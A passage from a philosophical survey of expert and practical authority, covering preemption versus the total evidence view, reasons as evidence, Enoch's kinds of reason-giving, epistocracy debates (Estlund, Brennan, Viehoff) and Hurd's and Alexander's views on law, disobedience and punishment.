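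Suppose the odds were even to begin with. The engineer is right 90 per cent of the time, so *E* is 90 divided by 10, or 9. The resident is right 70 per cent of the time and thinks the crack is old. If his mistakes are independent of hers, *R* is 30 divided by 70, or about 0.43. The odds that the crack is new are then about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79 per cent, which is how often the engineer was right when they disagreed.

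Now suppose the resident's impression comes entirely from the dust, which the engineer has examined and weighed correctly. Given her opinion, he is equally likely to have that impression whether the crack is old or new. *R* is therefore 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and he loses nothing by leaving his impression out. So preemption is the limiting case of the total evidence view, in which the expert has already taken into account everything the hearer knows. If the resident used 0.43 for *R* here, he would be double-counting the dust.

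*R* can also be much smaller. If the resident finds a five-year-old photograph of what looks like the same crack, and the engineer hasn't seen it, *R* might be 1/99. The chance that the crack is new would then fall to 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent, although the engineer is just as reliable as before. So how much of their own evidence a hearer should set aside depends both on how reliable the expert is and on how much of that evidence she has already used.

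### Apprentices and other recent objections

An expert who has considered everything may still leave some of it out when advising the hearer. If the engineer says only "new", the resident can't tell whether it was a close call, though his own impression may still give him some idea. Leonard's objection to preemption depends on the expert leaving out information of this kind.

In Leonard's example, Fiona goes to hospital with a sore foot, and a test will show whether she has condition A or condition B. A medical intern, who is good but not yet an expert, reads the results and tells her it is A. An experienced physician, who has also examined the results, hears this and says she agrees. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly more confident than if only the physician had spoken. But if an authority's word replaces all other evidence, the intern's opinion no longer counts, and Fiona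 should be equally confident either way.

Some defenders of preemption might say that an authority's word excludes only evidence against it, so the intern's agreement can still count. Leonard then changes the case so that the intern says B. Fiona should now be slightly less confident of A, but this version of the view requires her to ignore the intern. She also can't stop treating the physician as an authority, as she might if the physician had prescribed 40,000 doses of a painkiller an hour, because one intern's disagreement only makes the physician a little more likely to be wrong about this case.

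Suppose the physician is right 90 per cent of the time and the intern 80 per cent. If they made their mistakes independently, Fiona should be 97 per cent confident of A if they agreed and 69 per cent if they disagreed. The real difference would be smaller, because both doctors read the same test, but Leonard needs only a small one. A defender of preemption might answer that the physician had heard the intern's opinion and already allowed for it. But the physician just said "A", as she would have without the intern. If she had told Fiona that she was 90 per cent sure at first but only 85 per cent sure after hearing the intern, Fiona could have adopted the 85 per cent figure and ignored the intern.

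In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz add assumptions about reliability to a formal model that Grundmann and others use, and show that preemption is false under those assumptions. Grundmann has extended preemption to disagreements between equals, arguing in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* that it handles them better than the total evidence view does.

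Other recent work is about what follows if preemption is wrong. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines whether people would still have any duty to believe those who know better. Lange develops a total evidence account of deference to artificial intelligence in *Deference to AI* (2025).

Butzer (2026) discusses a related use of the word "preemption". Endre Begby argued that a speaker can weaken evidence before the hearer meets it, by warning him that others will disagree and be wrong. Butzer denies that such warnings have any epistemic force. Bayes's rule suggests that they could have some, but only if the speaker knows what the others will say and has given it proper weight. A cult leader, for example, can often predict his critics' arguments accurately without having an answer to them.

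### Authority over belief and over action

Most epistemologists treat an expert's word as evidence that people use in making up their own minds. McMyler thinks this commits them to more than they realise, and in *Theoretical Anarchism* he compares them with philosophical anarchists such as Wolff, who take a similar view of orders. An anarchist can agree that an order, such as a captain's on a sinking ship, is sometimes a good reason to act, but he denies that an order can ever be a reason to suspend his own judgment about what to do.

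McMyler imagines a climate scientist telling a man that human activity is warming the planet, although his own experience suggests that average temperatures are falling. She is asking him not to assess an argument but to take her word over his own judgment, as an officer asks a soldier to do. An anarchist thinks that a person who suspends his judgment cuts himself off from reasons, so there could be no reason to suspend it. If that is true of action, it seems to be true of belief as well. McMyler concludes that we should either accept scepticism about both practical authority and expert authority or reject both, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between them.

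McMyler considers two differences that Elizabeth Anscombe proposed between obeying an order and believing a speaker. One is that a soldier can obey an order he thinks is mistaken, but a person who thinks an expert is mistaken does not believe her. McMyler replies that the soldier thinks only that he would have no good reason to do what he was told if he had not been ordered to do it. A hearer can be in the same position. If a friend insists that something wildly improbable happened to him, we may believe him while recognising that we would never have believed it otherwise.

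This reply doesn't remove the difference between action and belief. What a person does is separate from what he thinks of it, so the owner of the leaky roof can pay the £5,000 while still thinking that the arbitrator got the figure wrong. Belief doesn't allow this kind of disagreement, because someone who believes his friend's story no longer thinks it is false.

Anscombe's other difference is that a person in authority can make an action right by deciding on it, as when someone chooses which side of the road everyone will drive on, but no expert can make a claim true by asserting it. McMyler accepts this for coordination problems, but points out that an arbitrator deciding whether one side broke a contract, for example, has to find an answer that is already correct. The arbitrator's decision gives the parties a good reason to act on it without making it correct, just as an expert's word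 can justify a belief without making it true.

McMyler has his own doubts about extending Raz's theory to belief. Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons for a kind of action, namely not acting on certain other reasons, and McMyler can't find anything in belief that corresponds to this. Evidence bears on whether something is true, which is a different sort of question from whether to believe it for one reason or another. He also doubts that preemption is enough for authority, since a person can let a thermometer replace his guess about the temperature without submitting to it. He suggests that an authority over belief or action takes on part of the responsibility for the hearer's getting things right, which only a person can do.

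Hurd and Raz can both accept McMyler's parallel, since Hurd denies that either orders or advice can require people to suspend their judgment, and Raz thinks that both can. The parallel, if it holds, challenges anyone who treats experts only as sources of evidence but thinks that governments can bind people by their orders. Such a person can reply that the only point of setting evidence aside is to get closer to the truth, and that the total evidence view already explains when that works. An order can have other purposes. The fire officer may need all the residents to stay outside even if one of them is right that he could reach his kitchen and get back safely, because the others would follow him in. That gives him a reason to stay outside, but not a reason to believe that he couldn't make the trip safely.

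## Can expert advice itself be a reason to act?

On Hurd's account, the engineer's advice gives the resident a reason to believe that he ought to stay out, but no new reason to stay out. Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence* (2009), hold that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if it is evidence that he ought to do it. The engineer's advice is good evidence that the resident ought to stay out. If Kearns and Star are right, it is also a reason to stay out, and Hurd is wrong that advice never gives reasons for action.

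### Why reasons might be evidence

Part of the case for this thesis comes from language. People can say that wet ground is "a reason to believe it is raining and to take an umbrella", using "reason" once for both belief and action. That would be surprising if there were two very different kinds of reason. But Hurd could accept the sentence and add that wet ground bears on whether to take an umbrella only because it makes rain likely.

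Another argument starts from how people decide what to do. Kearns and Star think any fact that can reliably help someone conclude that he ought to act is a reason to act. Otherwise, they say, a person could work out what he ought to do without knowing any reason for doing it, which they find hard to accept. Hurd would readily accept that this can happen. If the engineer says only "keep out", the resident knows what to do and knows that there is some reason for it, but not what it is. People who consult experts are often in this position.

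People also use evidence to justify themselves to others. Hurd observed that it is odd for an adviser to say "because I advised you to". But a father who keeps his infected daughter home from nursery can naturally explain that the doctor told him to. His answer shows that he acted sensibly, but Hurd could still be right that only the infection counted in favour of keeping her home.

Kearns and Star also think they can explain why some reasons are stronger than others. On their account, a stronger reason makes it more probable that one ought to act. A man's excruciating pain is a stronger reason to help him than his offer of five pounds, because the pain makes it more probable that one ought to help.

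This explanation is less convincing for advice. Suppose an adviser who is never wrong tells the son to take his umbrella. Her word makes it certain that he ought to, so it is as strong a reason as there could be, even though the worst he risks is a wet coat. Then his sister asks him to leave the umbrella for her. If the reasons for taking it outweighed the reasons against by only 5 points, and his sister's request adds 6 points against, he should leave it. But he can't tell this from the adviser's word. He has to find out how much the rain mattered, which suggests that he should have been weighing the rain all along.

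### Does advice make anything right?

Critics object that evidence often has nothing to do with why an action is right. If a reliable newspaper reports that people are starving, the report is evidence that its readers ought to send money to Oxfam. But the reason to send it is surely the starvation, which readers only learn about from the report. This is especially clear when the report is false and there is no starvation to relieve.

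Kearns and Star reply that good evidence can sometimes make an action right. Someone who reads the newspaper's report and does nothing may be acting immorally even if the report is mistaken. Many people would say the same of the father who ignored his doctor, even though the rash was only prickly heat.

They also argue that the objection would rule out most ordinary reasons. In some remote possible world starving might be pleasant, so even the fact that people are starving only indicates that they are badly off. A critic can answer that starvation causes the harm and a newspaper report of it doesn't. Kearns and Star (2013), in *Weighing Reasons*, consider a similar answer and say that their opponents need to explain why some facts connected with a harm share its importance and others don't. That request is fair, but a critic can begin by pointing out that ending the starvation would end the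 harm, while suppressing the report would not.

The philosopher John Broome gives an example closer to expert advice, in which a reliable book says that everyone ought to eat cabbage. He thinks the book's statement could be evidence that one ought to eat cabbage without helping to explain why. Kearns and Star reply that he has only assumed this is possible. They leave open whether the statement helps to explain why one ought to eat cabbage, and say that it could be a reason to eat it even if it doesn't.

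Littlejohn, in *Do Reasons and Evidence Share the Same Residence?* (2016), considers the same objection with a guru in place of the book. He doesn't find it convincing as it stands, since a fact might be evidence that an action is right and also help to make it right. He is more worried about whose evidence counts. In his example, Agnes controls the lights in a building with a million rooms, and for each room she has very strong evidence that she ought to light it. Her guru tells her that there is exactly one room she ought not to light, but dies before he can say which. If Agnes's own evidence settled what she ought to do, she ought to light each room. But she ought not to light them all, so something she doesn't know must settle what she ought to do.

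Kearns and Star can accept that result because they distinguish the evidence that exists from the evidence a person has. A bomb that nobody has found is still evidence that people ought to leave the building. But this brings them closer to Hurd, who also thinks that what people ought to do may depend on facts they don't know.

### Counting the advice once

Hurd's own account suggests a different objection, that the son would count the rain twice if he treated the forecaster's advice as a further reason to act.

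Kearns and Star's work provides the basis for a good answer. In one example, a man called John tells someone his name and hears the other person repeat it. The repetition gives a bystander evidence that the man is called John, but it gives John none, because it isn't independent of what he already knew. They say the same about reasons for action, so advice need not add its full strength to the reasons a person already has.

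The resident can therefore treat the engineer's advice as a reason to stay out without counting the crack twice, just as he can when deciding what to believe. Double-counting is a mistake in combining reasons, so it doesn't show that advice isn't a reason to act.

Even so, advice still differs from a request, which would count even if the son already knew everything about the weather.

Broome also objects that weighing evidence can't be the same as weighing reasons, because reasons to do something are weighed only against reasons not to do it. Suppose Professor Brassica writes in a book that everyone ought to eat cabbage, and Professor Arnica writes in another that Brassica's experiments were flawed. Arnica has weakened the evidence that people ought to eat cabbage without giving anyone a reason not to eat it.

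Kearns and Star deny that last claim. If Stephen is in pain, Daniel has a reason to give him painkillers. If Stephen doesn't mind the pain, that reason is weaker, but Daniel has no reason to withhold the painkillers. This is a good reply to Broome, though it doesn't show that reasons are evidence. Hurd could agree that some facts weaken reasons, and that others, like Arnica's criticism, weaken people's grounds for believing that there are reasons.

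### A minimal kind of authority

If an expert's word can be a reason to act, the expert might seem to have some practical authority. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, define practical authority as authority over what people do, as opposed to what they believe. Under their definition, the expert would have it. This kind of authority need not exclude any other reasons, so it is much weaker than practical authority in Hurd's sense.

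Star and Delmas reach this view by simplifying Raz's statement of the problem. Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another person's. They ask instead how anyone could be justified in being subject to directives from outside himself, and they count any fact that gives him a reason as a directive. If someone in front of him is in pain, her pain is a directive to help her. Commands are also directives in this sense, though the reasons they give derive from other reasons.

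The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines an alarm clock with a recorded voice that says "You must get out of bed now!" He thinks the sleeper may do well to treat this as a binding order, but that the clock has no authority over him. Star and Delmas think the clock might have practical authority if it reliably gets him to do what he already has reason to do.

They use a similar argument against Raz's claim that experts on eighteenth-century farming are authorities on their subject without having authority over anyone. These experts have no authority over someone with no interest in old farming methods, just as a sergeant has none over people outside the army. But once someone wants to form beliefs about the subject, the experts have authority over what he believes.

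The definition is consistent, but it is too broad to settle the dispute with Hurd. Under it, the engineer, the fire officer and the crack in the wall all have practical authority. It doesn't answer Hurd's question of what the officer's order could add to the reasons the crack already gave the resident.

### Pointing out reasons and creating them

David Enoch's distinction between three ways of giving someone a reason is more useful here. Brian Bix (2012) explains it in a review of Enoch's *Reason-Giving and the Law* for the online journal Jotwell:

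- *Epistemic* reason-giving points out a reason that the hearer already had. For example, someone might remind a friend who is about to do something rash that he ought to set his children a good example.
- *Triggering* changes the facts so that a reason the hearer already had applies to his situation. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives a customer on a tight budget a reason to buy less of it, whether or not the grocer cares how much he buys.
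- *Robust* reason-giving creates a reason through the speaker's intention to create one. In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), Enoch asks someone to read his draft of a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest her. She had no reason to read it before he asked, and now she does.

Enoch thinks that even requests work by triggering a reason the hearer already had, such as a reason to do small favours for people who ask. He therefore treats robust reason-giving as a special kind of triggering, in which the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason and the hearer recognises this intention and responds to it. In *Sovereignty in Silence*, Hurd had already said much the same about requests.

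The intentions can't be enough by themselves. A robber also intends his victim to see that he is trying to give the victim a reason to hand over his wallet. Enoch also appeals to the normative background, the reasons and duties that already apply to the people involved. People have standing reasons to help their friends when asked, but none to do favours for robbers, so the victim's only reason for complying is to avoid getting hurt.

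Requests and orders therefore both belong in the robust group. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* describes the reasons that requests create as in some sense discretionary, whereas an order is supposed to leave the hearer no discretion. Whether an order succeeds depends on whether the hearer already had a reason to do what this person orders. Theories of authority try to explain that prior reason.

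On Hurd's view, advice is epistemic reason-giving. If Kearns and Star are right, it is closer to triggering, because the engineer creates a new piece of evidence by speaking, much as the grocer creates a new price. But the engineer is trying to tell the resident about a reason, not to create one, and she would have had no need to speak if he had already known everything she knew.

One speaker can do all three. A surgeon who tells a patient to stop smoking may explain what smoking is doing to his arteries, add that she won't operate until he stops, and ask him to do it for her sake. Only the explanation depends on her knowing more about arteries than he does.

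### The financial expert

Darwall doesn't think that superior knowledge can give one person practical authority over another. He imagines entrusting his retirement savings to a financial expert (quoted in full in McBride 2011, *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*). Darwall has good reasons to provide for his old age, and he stipulates that he would do better by following her directives than his own judgment, so she seems to pass Raz's test. But if he ignores her and buys something else, he has only been foolish, because he had no duty to obey her and she has no right to hold him to account.

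Darwall concludes that a person can give others reasons that preempt their own only if she has the standing to hold them accountable. She can't get that standing just because she knows more than they do or because doing as she says has good results.

Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that she passes his test for it. Once she names a fund, Darwall should believe it is the right one, because she is an expert. He then knows which fund to buy as well as she does, so he would gain nothing by also treating her word as binding. A law about which side of the road to drive on is different, because drivers would have no reason to keep left without it.

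This reply concedes much to Hurd, since the expert's advice affects what Darwall does only by giving him a belief. The reply may also prove too much. McBride notes that, by the same reasoning, Raz's test would not by itself make the expert an authority on what to believe, since she no longer knows better than her client once he believes her.

It also assumes that the client keeps believing her. Suppose she tells him to hold the fund for twenty years, and it loses a third of its value in the second year. He may panic and decide that she was wrong. She still knows better than he does, and he would do better to treat the question as closed.

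### When following works better than weighing

In his 2007 article, Himma argues against Raz without relying on Darwall's idea of accountability. His example is a doctor who tells him to eat more fruit and vegetables. It makes sense for him to give her opinion great weight, but if he lets it replace his judgment, he gives up the freedom to act on his own view of the reasons. Nobody has a greater interest in his welfare than he does, so he should keep that freedom whenever he can get the benefit of her advice without losing it.

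As evidence that people think this way, Himma describes patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' recommendations against the latest research. Many of these doctors are generalists who can't keep up with every field. Perhaps patients should still accept the recommendation in most disagreements, but Himma thinks they can do so by giving it enough weight.

Himma accepts that this won't always work. A patient who knows he can't competently assess his doctor's advice may do better to follow it without question, because second-guessing it risks a disastrous mistake. Himma is tempted to think that people are seldom competent to second-guess an authority, but says that only empirical evidence could settle how often they are.

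A patient who weighs his doctor's advice against his own doubts may make the same mistake as the resident who trusts himself over the engineer in the wrong cases. He would avoid it if he weighed his doubts perfectly, but a frightened patient can't always tell how much weight they deserve. He may therefore do better with a rule of following the doctor than by weighing her advice as best he can.

The patient then has a reason to stop reopening the question, which is a reason for action that Hurd's account of advice leaves out. Moore allows for such reasons. But this one comes from the patient's own unreliability and doesn't make him answerable to the doctor. If he breaks his rule and skips the tablets, he has let himself down, and the doctor has no more cause for complaint than Darwall's financial expert does.

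Star and Delmas don't think practical authority requires that people can be blamed for disobedience. Suppose a man hires a life coach, who orders him to get up at seven. They think the coach has practical authority because people can criticise the man as imprudent if he stays in bed, even if they don't blame him for disobeying. Their dispute with Darwall seems to be mostly about the word "authority", because both sides could agree that the man is foolish and has wronged nobody.

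### Where the extra reason comes from

Life coaches complicate the argument because people hire them. Star and Delmas imagine a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about someone and gives that person a life-changing instruction. Most people would give the stranger less authority than a coach. A follower of Darwall could say this is because only the coach has a contract. Star and Delmas reply that the client also has good grounds to trust the coach but not the stranger.

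An adviser's track record and a contract with him seem to affect our reasons differently. If a stranger could prove that he had given excellent advice to hundreds of people, we would have much more reason to believe him, but still no duty to obey him. A contract with a coach mostly binds the coach. The client owes the fee, but if the coach advises him to get up at seven, he can stay in bed without breaking his word unless he has promised to get up then.

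If he has promised, he has an extra reason to get up, whether or not seven is the best time. This is Hobbes's case of a man who covenants to follow counsel. His obligation is to whoever received the promise, so a patient who promises his wife that he will follow the doctor's advice owes it to her to do so.

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, points out that a boxer who enters the ring waives his right not to be hit. This changes what his opponent may do to him but doesn't oblige him to stay for another round, as a promise would. A patient who consents to an operation likewise allows the surgeon to cut him open, but he can still change his mind. If the surgeon tells him not to eat beforehand, he must either fast or withdraw, because he agreed to the operation on her terms.

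In other cases people rely on the hearer to do as the expert says. When climbers rope together behind a guide, each trusts the others to stop when she says "stop". A climber who ignores her endangers the others, and he knew when he tied on that they would depend on him. Reliance without that knowledge probably isn't enough. In an example Adams uses, Kant's neighbours plan their day around his regular walk without his knowing, and he would hardly wrong them by staying at home.

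Finally, the expert may have a role that includes the power to give orders. Adams contrasts a colleague's request to attend a meeting with an order from the boss. A busy employee can weigh the request against his other work, but the order settles the matter as far as his job is concerned, even if the colleague knows more about the meeting. A passer-by who tells a smoker to stop has no such role, so the smoker may question his standing to give orders even if he is right about smoking.

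| Case | What adds a reason to the advice | If the adviser turns out to be no expert |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor tells a patient to eat less salt | Nothing | He has no reason to follow her advice |
| A client has promised his coach to get up at seven | The promise | He may still be bound, unless the coach deceived him about his skill |
| A surgeon tells a patient to fast before an operation | His consent to the operation on her terms | He should withdraw |
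| A guide tells a roped climber to stop | The other climbers' reliance on him | He may still have to stop, because the others expect him to |
| An army doctor orders a soldier to stay in bed | Her role | The order stands until someone with the power to cancel it does so |

"Doctor's orders" are usually advice, like the advice about salt. The patient can refuse, and then the doctor can only try to persuade him. The army doctor can give a real order, which would bind the soldier even if the soldier had been the better doctor in civilian life.

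## Does knowing best give experts a right to be obeyed?

The army doctor can give orders because the army gave her a rank, though it presumably did so partly because she knew medicine. Plato wanted to choose a city's rulers for their knowledge too, by putting philosophers in charge. The argument is that some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at telling which, so those who know best should rule and everyone else should obey them. Philosophers call this kind of government epistocracy.

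In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts the premises but thinks that anyone who draws this conclusion commits the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He agrees that it would be stupid to choose a patient's treatment by vote. But a doctor may operate mainly because the patient consents, and most people have never consented to their government.

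In an earlier essay, Estlund explained that the inference is tempting because, if some people know what a society ought to do, that looks like a strong reason to give them the power to make sure it is done, even if other moral considerations might outweigh that reason.

Estlund thinks reasonable doubt can defeat this reason. Even if Catholic doctrine is true and the pope knows God's will, he denies that anyone may coerce an atheist, who doesn't believe this, on the basis of that doctrine. He holds that a justification for political power has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A racist's point of view is not qualified, so his objections don't count, but a qualified point of view can still be mistaken. Since some reasonable people will doubt any group's claim to know best, no group can rule on that basis.

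In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this to a proposal to give economists extra votes. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

But Estlund doesn't think that numbers are enough. If democracy mattered only because it was fair, he argues, we could toss a coin between the candidates and save the cost of an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, which tends to reach correct verdicts and binds people even when it gets one wrong. A jailer shouldn't free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. Likewise, people should still pay a tax that is somewhat too high if the law was properly passed. Knowledge therefore matters in Estlund's theory, but it supports obedience to a procedure that reasonable people can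 accept, not to the people who know most. The theory depends heavily on which points of view count as qualified, and he leaves that open.

### Incompetent voters

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, wants to take the vote away from people who know too little about politics or reason too badly about it. He doesn't think this commits the expert/boss fallacy. In a passage that Econlib (2011) quotes, he says the fallacy is to treat expertise as a sufficient reason for someone to hold power over others, whereas he argues that incompetence is a sufficient reason for someone not to hold it. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, calls this an "anti-authority tenet".

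Brennan imagines a jury that ignores the whole trial and convicts the defendant. Another jury convicts because its members believe bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third because the defendant is a Muslim. He thinks that none of these verdicts binds the defendant, even if the defendant is guilty. The verdict would still not bind him if most juries were competent, or if this one had decided all its other cases well. Brennan applies the same principle to elections, because governments also impose serious decisions on people by force. In a country with 50 million voters, each has one fifty-millionth of the power over everyone else, and Brennan asks what entitles an ignorant voter to even that small share of power over him.

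So Brennan uses Estlund's question to challenge democracy. But he must answer the same question once the incompetent have lost the vote, because the remaining voters then have more power over those excluded. He concedes that restricted voting also fails Estlund's test of acceptability. He argues only that it would be less unjust than letting incompetent people rule, and would probably produce better decisions.

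I doubt the comparison with juries can show this. A court can sometimes discover that twelve jurors ignored the evidence, and it can order a new trial. Nobody can find out how millions of voters made up their minds, so the government would need a general test of competence. People who disagree about politics will disagree about what belongs in that test. Even if Brennan is right about who should vote, it doesn't follow that the voters' better knowledge obliges anyone to obey the winners.

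### Finding the expert

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that people who discuss epistocracy often treat two claims as one. The "expertise-obedience claim" is that people have a duty to obey someone because she is an expert. The "expertise-office claim" is that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from something other than their expertise, as the army doctor's authority does.

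He denies that expertise gives governments a right to be obeyed, but he doesn't rely on Estlund's idea of acceptability. He thinks the best argument for such a right is close to Raz's, that obeying an expert makes up for a person's own poor judgment. This argument can work in an emergency. Suppose a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who can't treat him herself tells a second passenger what to do. The second passenger already has a duty to help if he easily can, and obeying the doctor is the best way to do it. The doctor doesn't need any special knowledge of morality.

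Governments, however, usually claim to settle the moral question as well. They require parents to send their children to school whether or not the parents think education is important enough. Viehoff infers that experts could have this kind of authority only if they were good at judging what people ought to do overall and people could recognise them.

He adds that people usually have to be much better at recognising the expert than at answering the original questions. That seems too strict. Suppose a citizen answers 70 per cent of political questions correctly and the expert answers 90 per cent correctly. If the people he might mistake for her were always wrong, he would have to pick her at least 78 per cent of the time to gain by obeying. But if they were right half the time, he would need to pick her just over half the time.

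Viehoff is more convincing when he argues that most citizens also have to pick the same expert, since a government claims authority over nearly everyone in its territory. We can agree on who is a good shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because we can all tell whether our shoes fit. But we can judge someone's record on moral questions only by our own moral views, so people who disagree about morality will pick different moral experts. They might agree that someone is unbiased and thoughtful, but that will be true of too many people to single out a ruler.

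Citizens could instead follow people with some other feature that happens to correlate with expertise, as children obey their parents without knowing why they should. But anyone who wanted power would then try to acquire that feature without the expertise. If citizens didn't know why they were following these people, they wouldn't notice when the feature no longer indicated expertise.

This argument is strong against obeying moral experts but weaker where the expertise is about facts, since people with very different politics can agree that a laboratory is good at testing water. Viehoff allows that the government's chief scientist may have authority over citizens if they have democratically given themselves a duty to limit the spread of a disease and obeying the scientist is the best way to fulfil it. He doesn't regard this as a central case of political authority, because the citizens have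 already decided what to aim for.

Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, points out that expertise could be part of what justifies authority even if it isn't enough on its own. Raz took this position in his reply to Darwall, accepting that expertise supports practical authority only in combination with other things, such as a need to coordinate or to draw an exact line where reason leaves the boundary vague. Peter also thinks expertise can help justify political authority. But she thinks governments usually need another justification, based on citizens' accountability to one another, because most political questions are so complicated that people can validly challenge anyone's claim to expertise on them.

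Viehoff sees no reason why an expert should deserve an office any more than a Nobel Prize or a note of congratulations. But voters still have some reason to choose a candidate they can tell is more reliable. If people are going to do what the officeholder says anyway, they will be better off with a more reliable person in office, whether or not they can tell that she is more reliable.

### Laws as evidence

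Hurd denies that either knowing best or winning an election gives rulers a right to be obeyed. Her example is a law that all contracts must be in writing. She thinks the law is only evidence of reasons people already had to write their contracts down, such as preventing fraud and having a clear record of what they agreed. Most people would say that the law itself gives them a reason. Two old friends who have traded on a handshake for years might have little need to prevent fraud or keep a record. They would still have a good reason to sign something if the courts refused to enforce unwritten contracts, but that reason would come from what the courts do.

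Hurd thinks the same about laws that a majority supports. She argues that taking part in politics would be worth little if it led to worse results for everyone, and that popularity gives a wrong law no extra authority. She and Estlund therefore disagree about taxes. Suppose a democratic government charges someone £5,000 when his fair share is £4,000. Estlund thinks he owes the £5,000. Hurd thinks he had a duty to pay his fair share before there was any law, and that the tax bill is mistaken evidence of how much that share is. He may still have other reasons to pay the full amount, such as avoiding prison.

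On this view, a law deserves attention only if the people who made it are likely to know better than the person reading it. In *Sovereignty in Silence*, Hurd asks why citizens should consult the legislature about their duties rather than the Mormon Church, the Sierra Club or IBM. She points to the legislature's resources and its safeguards against selfishness, and adds that legislators have to argue as if every citizen's interests counted equally, which private citizens seldom do.

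A majority of voters would have to be better than the individual citizen at judging what morality requires. Hurd admits that showing this would take a good deal of work. Under some assumptions, the majority does judge better. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time, and a citizen would do better to believe the opposite of what it decided. Voters also influence one another, and if they all take their opinions from the same newspaper, the majority will be no more reliable than the newspaper.

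### Driving on the same side

Raz objects that a legislature with only theoretical authority couldn't get people to coordinate. If a law to keep right were only evidence of what drivers already had reason to do, it would show them that keeping right was one acceptable arrangement, which they knew before the law was passed. They would still have no reason to choose right over left.

Hurd replies that a driver needs only some reason to expect the others to keep right. She compares drivers to people planning a picnic, who will stay at home if they think rain will put the others off. Everyone knows that picnickers listen to the forecast, so each of them can use it to predict what the others will probably do, although the forecaster has no authority to order anyone to the park. Hurd thinks a similar custom would grow up around a reliable legislature. People would get used to consulting it on questions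 that had a right answer, and would come to expect one another to consult it on questions that didn't. Once a driver thought most of the others would keep right, his existing duty not to endanger people would require him to keep right too.

This explains how people could coordinate without treating the law as a command. But the forecast is also evidence of rain, which the picnickers care about anyway, whereas the law isn't evidence that the right-hand side is better. The law works because everyone has heard of it and expects others to follow it, and a widely believed rumour could have the same effect. Passing the law gave drivers a reason to prefer the right that they didn't have before. In Enoch's terms, the legislature triggered that reason by changing the facts, which took no special knowledge of roads.

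Hurd can accept this without giving the law practical authority. If a driver turns a corner and finds everyone keeping left, he should keep left too, whatever the law is. But she can't say that the law merely describes duties that drivers had before it passed.

Keeping people off the grass is harder, because each person would like everyone else to stay off while he takes a short cut. Raz thinks a command could solve this by giving each person a new reason to stay off. Hurd answers that morality already requires people to cooperate in such cases. They can learn from the law what cooperation involves, and the threat of punishment can deter those who know but don't care.

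Her account of punishment weakens that threat. She thinks the state may punish people only for acting wrongly, and that breaking a law is only evidence that they did. A judge therefore has to decide in each case whether the defendant or the legislature was closer to the truth, and should let him off if the defendant was. Anyone confident that his own short cut was harmless would then have little reason to fear punishment.

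### When the person who disobeys is right

In *The Gap*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1991) agrees with Hurd that laws don't by themselves give people new moral reasons. But he thinks lawmakers can have good reason to demand obedience in every case, even though some people will have good reason to disobey.

Hurd's driver at the red light shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 drivers reach a red light late at night and 10 of them could safely drive on. If the law let drivers go whenever it was safe, 8 of those 10 might notice that it was, but 20 of the other 90 might wrongly think so. A strict rule makes 10 people wait needlessly. Allowing the exception would reduce that number to 2 but put 20 people in danger, so the strict rule is better. Yet each of the 8 who correctly saw that the road was safe would have good reason to go.

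Alexander calls the difference between what people have reason to do and what the rules should require of them "the gap". It arises because people make mistakes when they apply rules. Lawmakers make mistakes too, but he thinks they can often estimate the consequences better, because they have more expertise or because they are not deciding in the middle of a particular case.

Lawmakers can't close the gap by telling people to obey unless the reasons against obeying are stronger, because people would then act much as they would without the rule. Telling them to obey unless the reasons against are *much* stronger would still require obedience from people whose reasons against were only slightly stronger. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer suggested that officials should excuse people whose disobedience seems justified to them. Alexander replies that this would encourage too many others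 to risk disobeying, and that officials would still punish people who had made an honest mistake.

He concludes that it may be right to "punish ourselves for breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons". He admits that this is psychologically unstable, since few people like punishing someone who did the right thing. A police officer who catches one of the 8 drivers may even have good reason to break the rule that requires her to fine him. Automatic penalties would help. A policy of leniency that officials kept secret from the public would also help, though it would involve some deception.

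The gap is probably narrower than Alexander suggests, because people can't always tell whether their own judgment is right. In the example, 28 drivers think it is safe to go, and only 8 of them are right. A driver who knows these figures, and has no better evidence than the other 27, should expect to be wrong and should wait. The gap remains for someone with better evidence, such as a driver on a straight desert road who can see for miles.

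Hurd called an earlier version of this argument the most sophisticated defence of punishing civil disobedience she had met. But she thought it concerned how laws should guide people, not what authority laws have. She is right that having a good reason to demand obedience does not give one a right to it. An employer might have good reason to order all staff to follow a computer's recommendations, even though some staff would sometimes do better to ignore them. Still, Alexander's argument is a problem for Hurd's view of punishment. If courts acquitted everyone who turned out to be right, they would encourage disobedience by the 20 drivers who mistakenly think they are right.

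### Masks and banks

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised that masks were useful only for medical workers and people who knew or strongly suspected they were infected. Quigley recounts that the CDC kept to this advice well into 2020. After reversing it, the CDC was slow to emphasise that surgical masks work better than cloth ones and that N95 masks work better still.

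Anyone who followed this advice because the CDC knew about diseases had a reason to believe something about masks, and could weigh it against what other scientists were saying. Masks did not become more effective when the agency changed its mind. On Hurd's account, people had had the same reasons to wear them all along, but had received misleading evidence.

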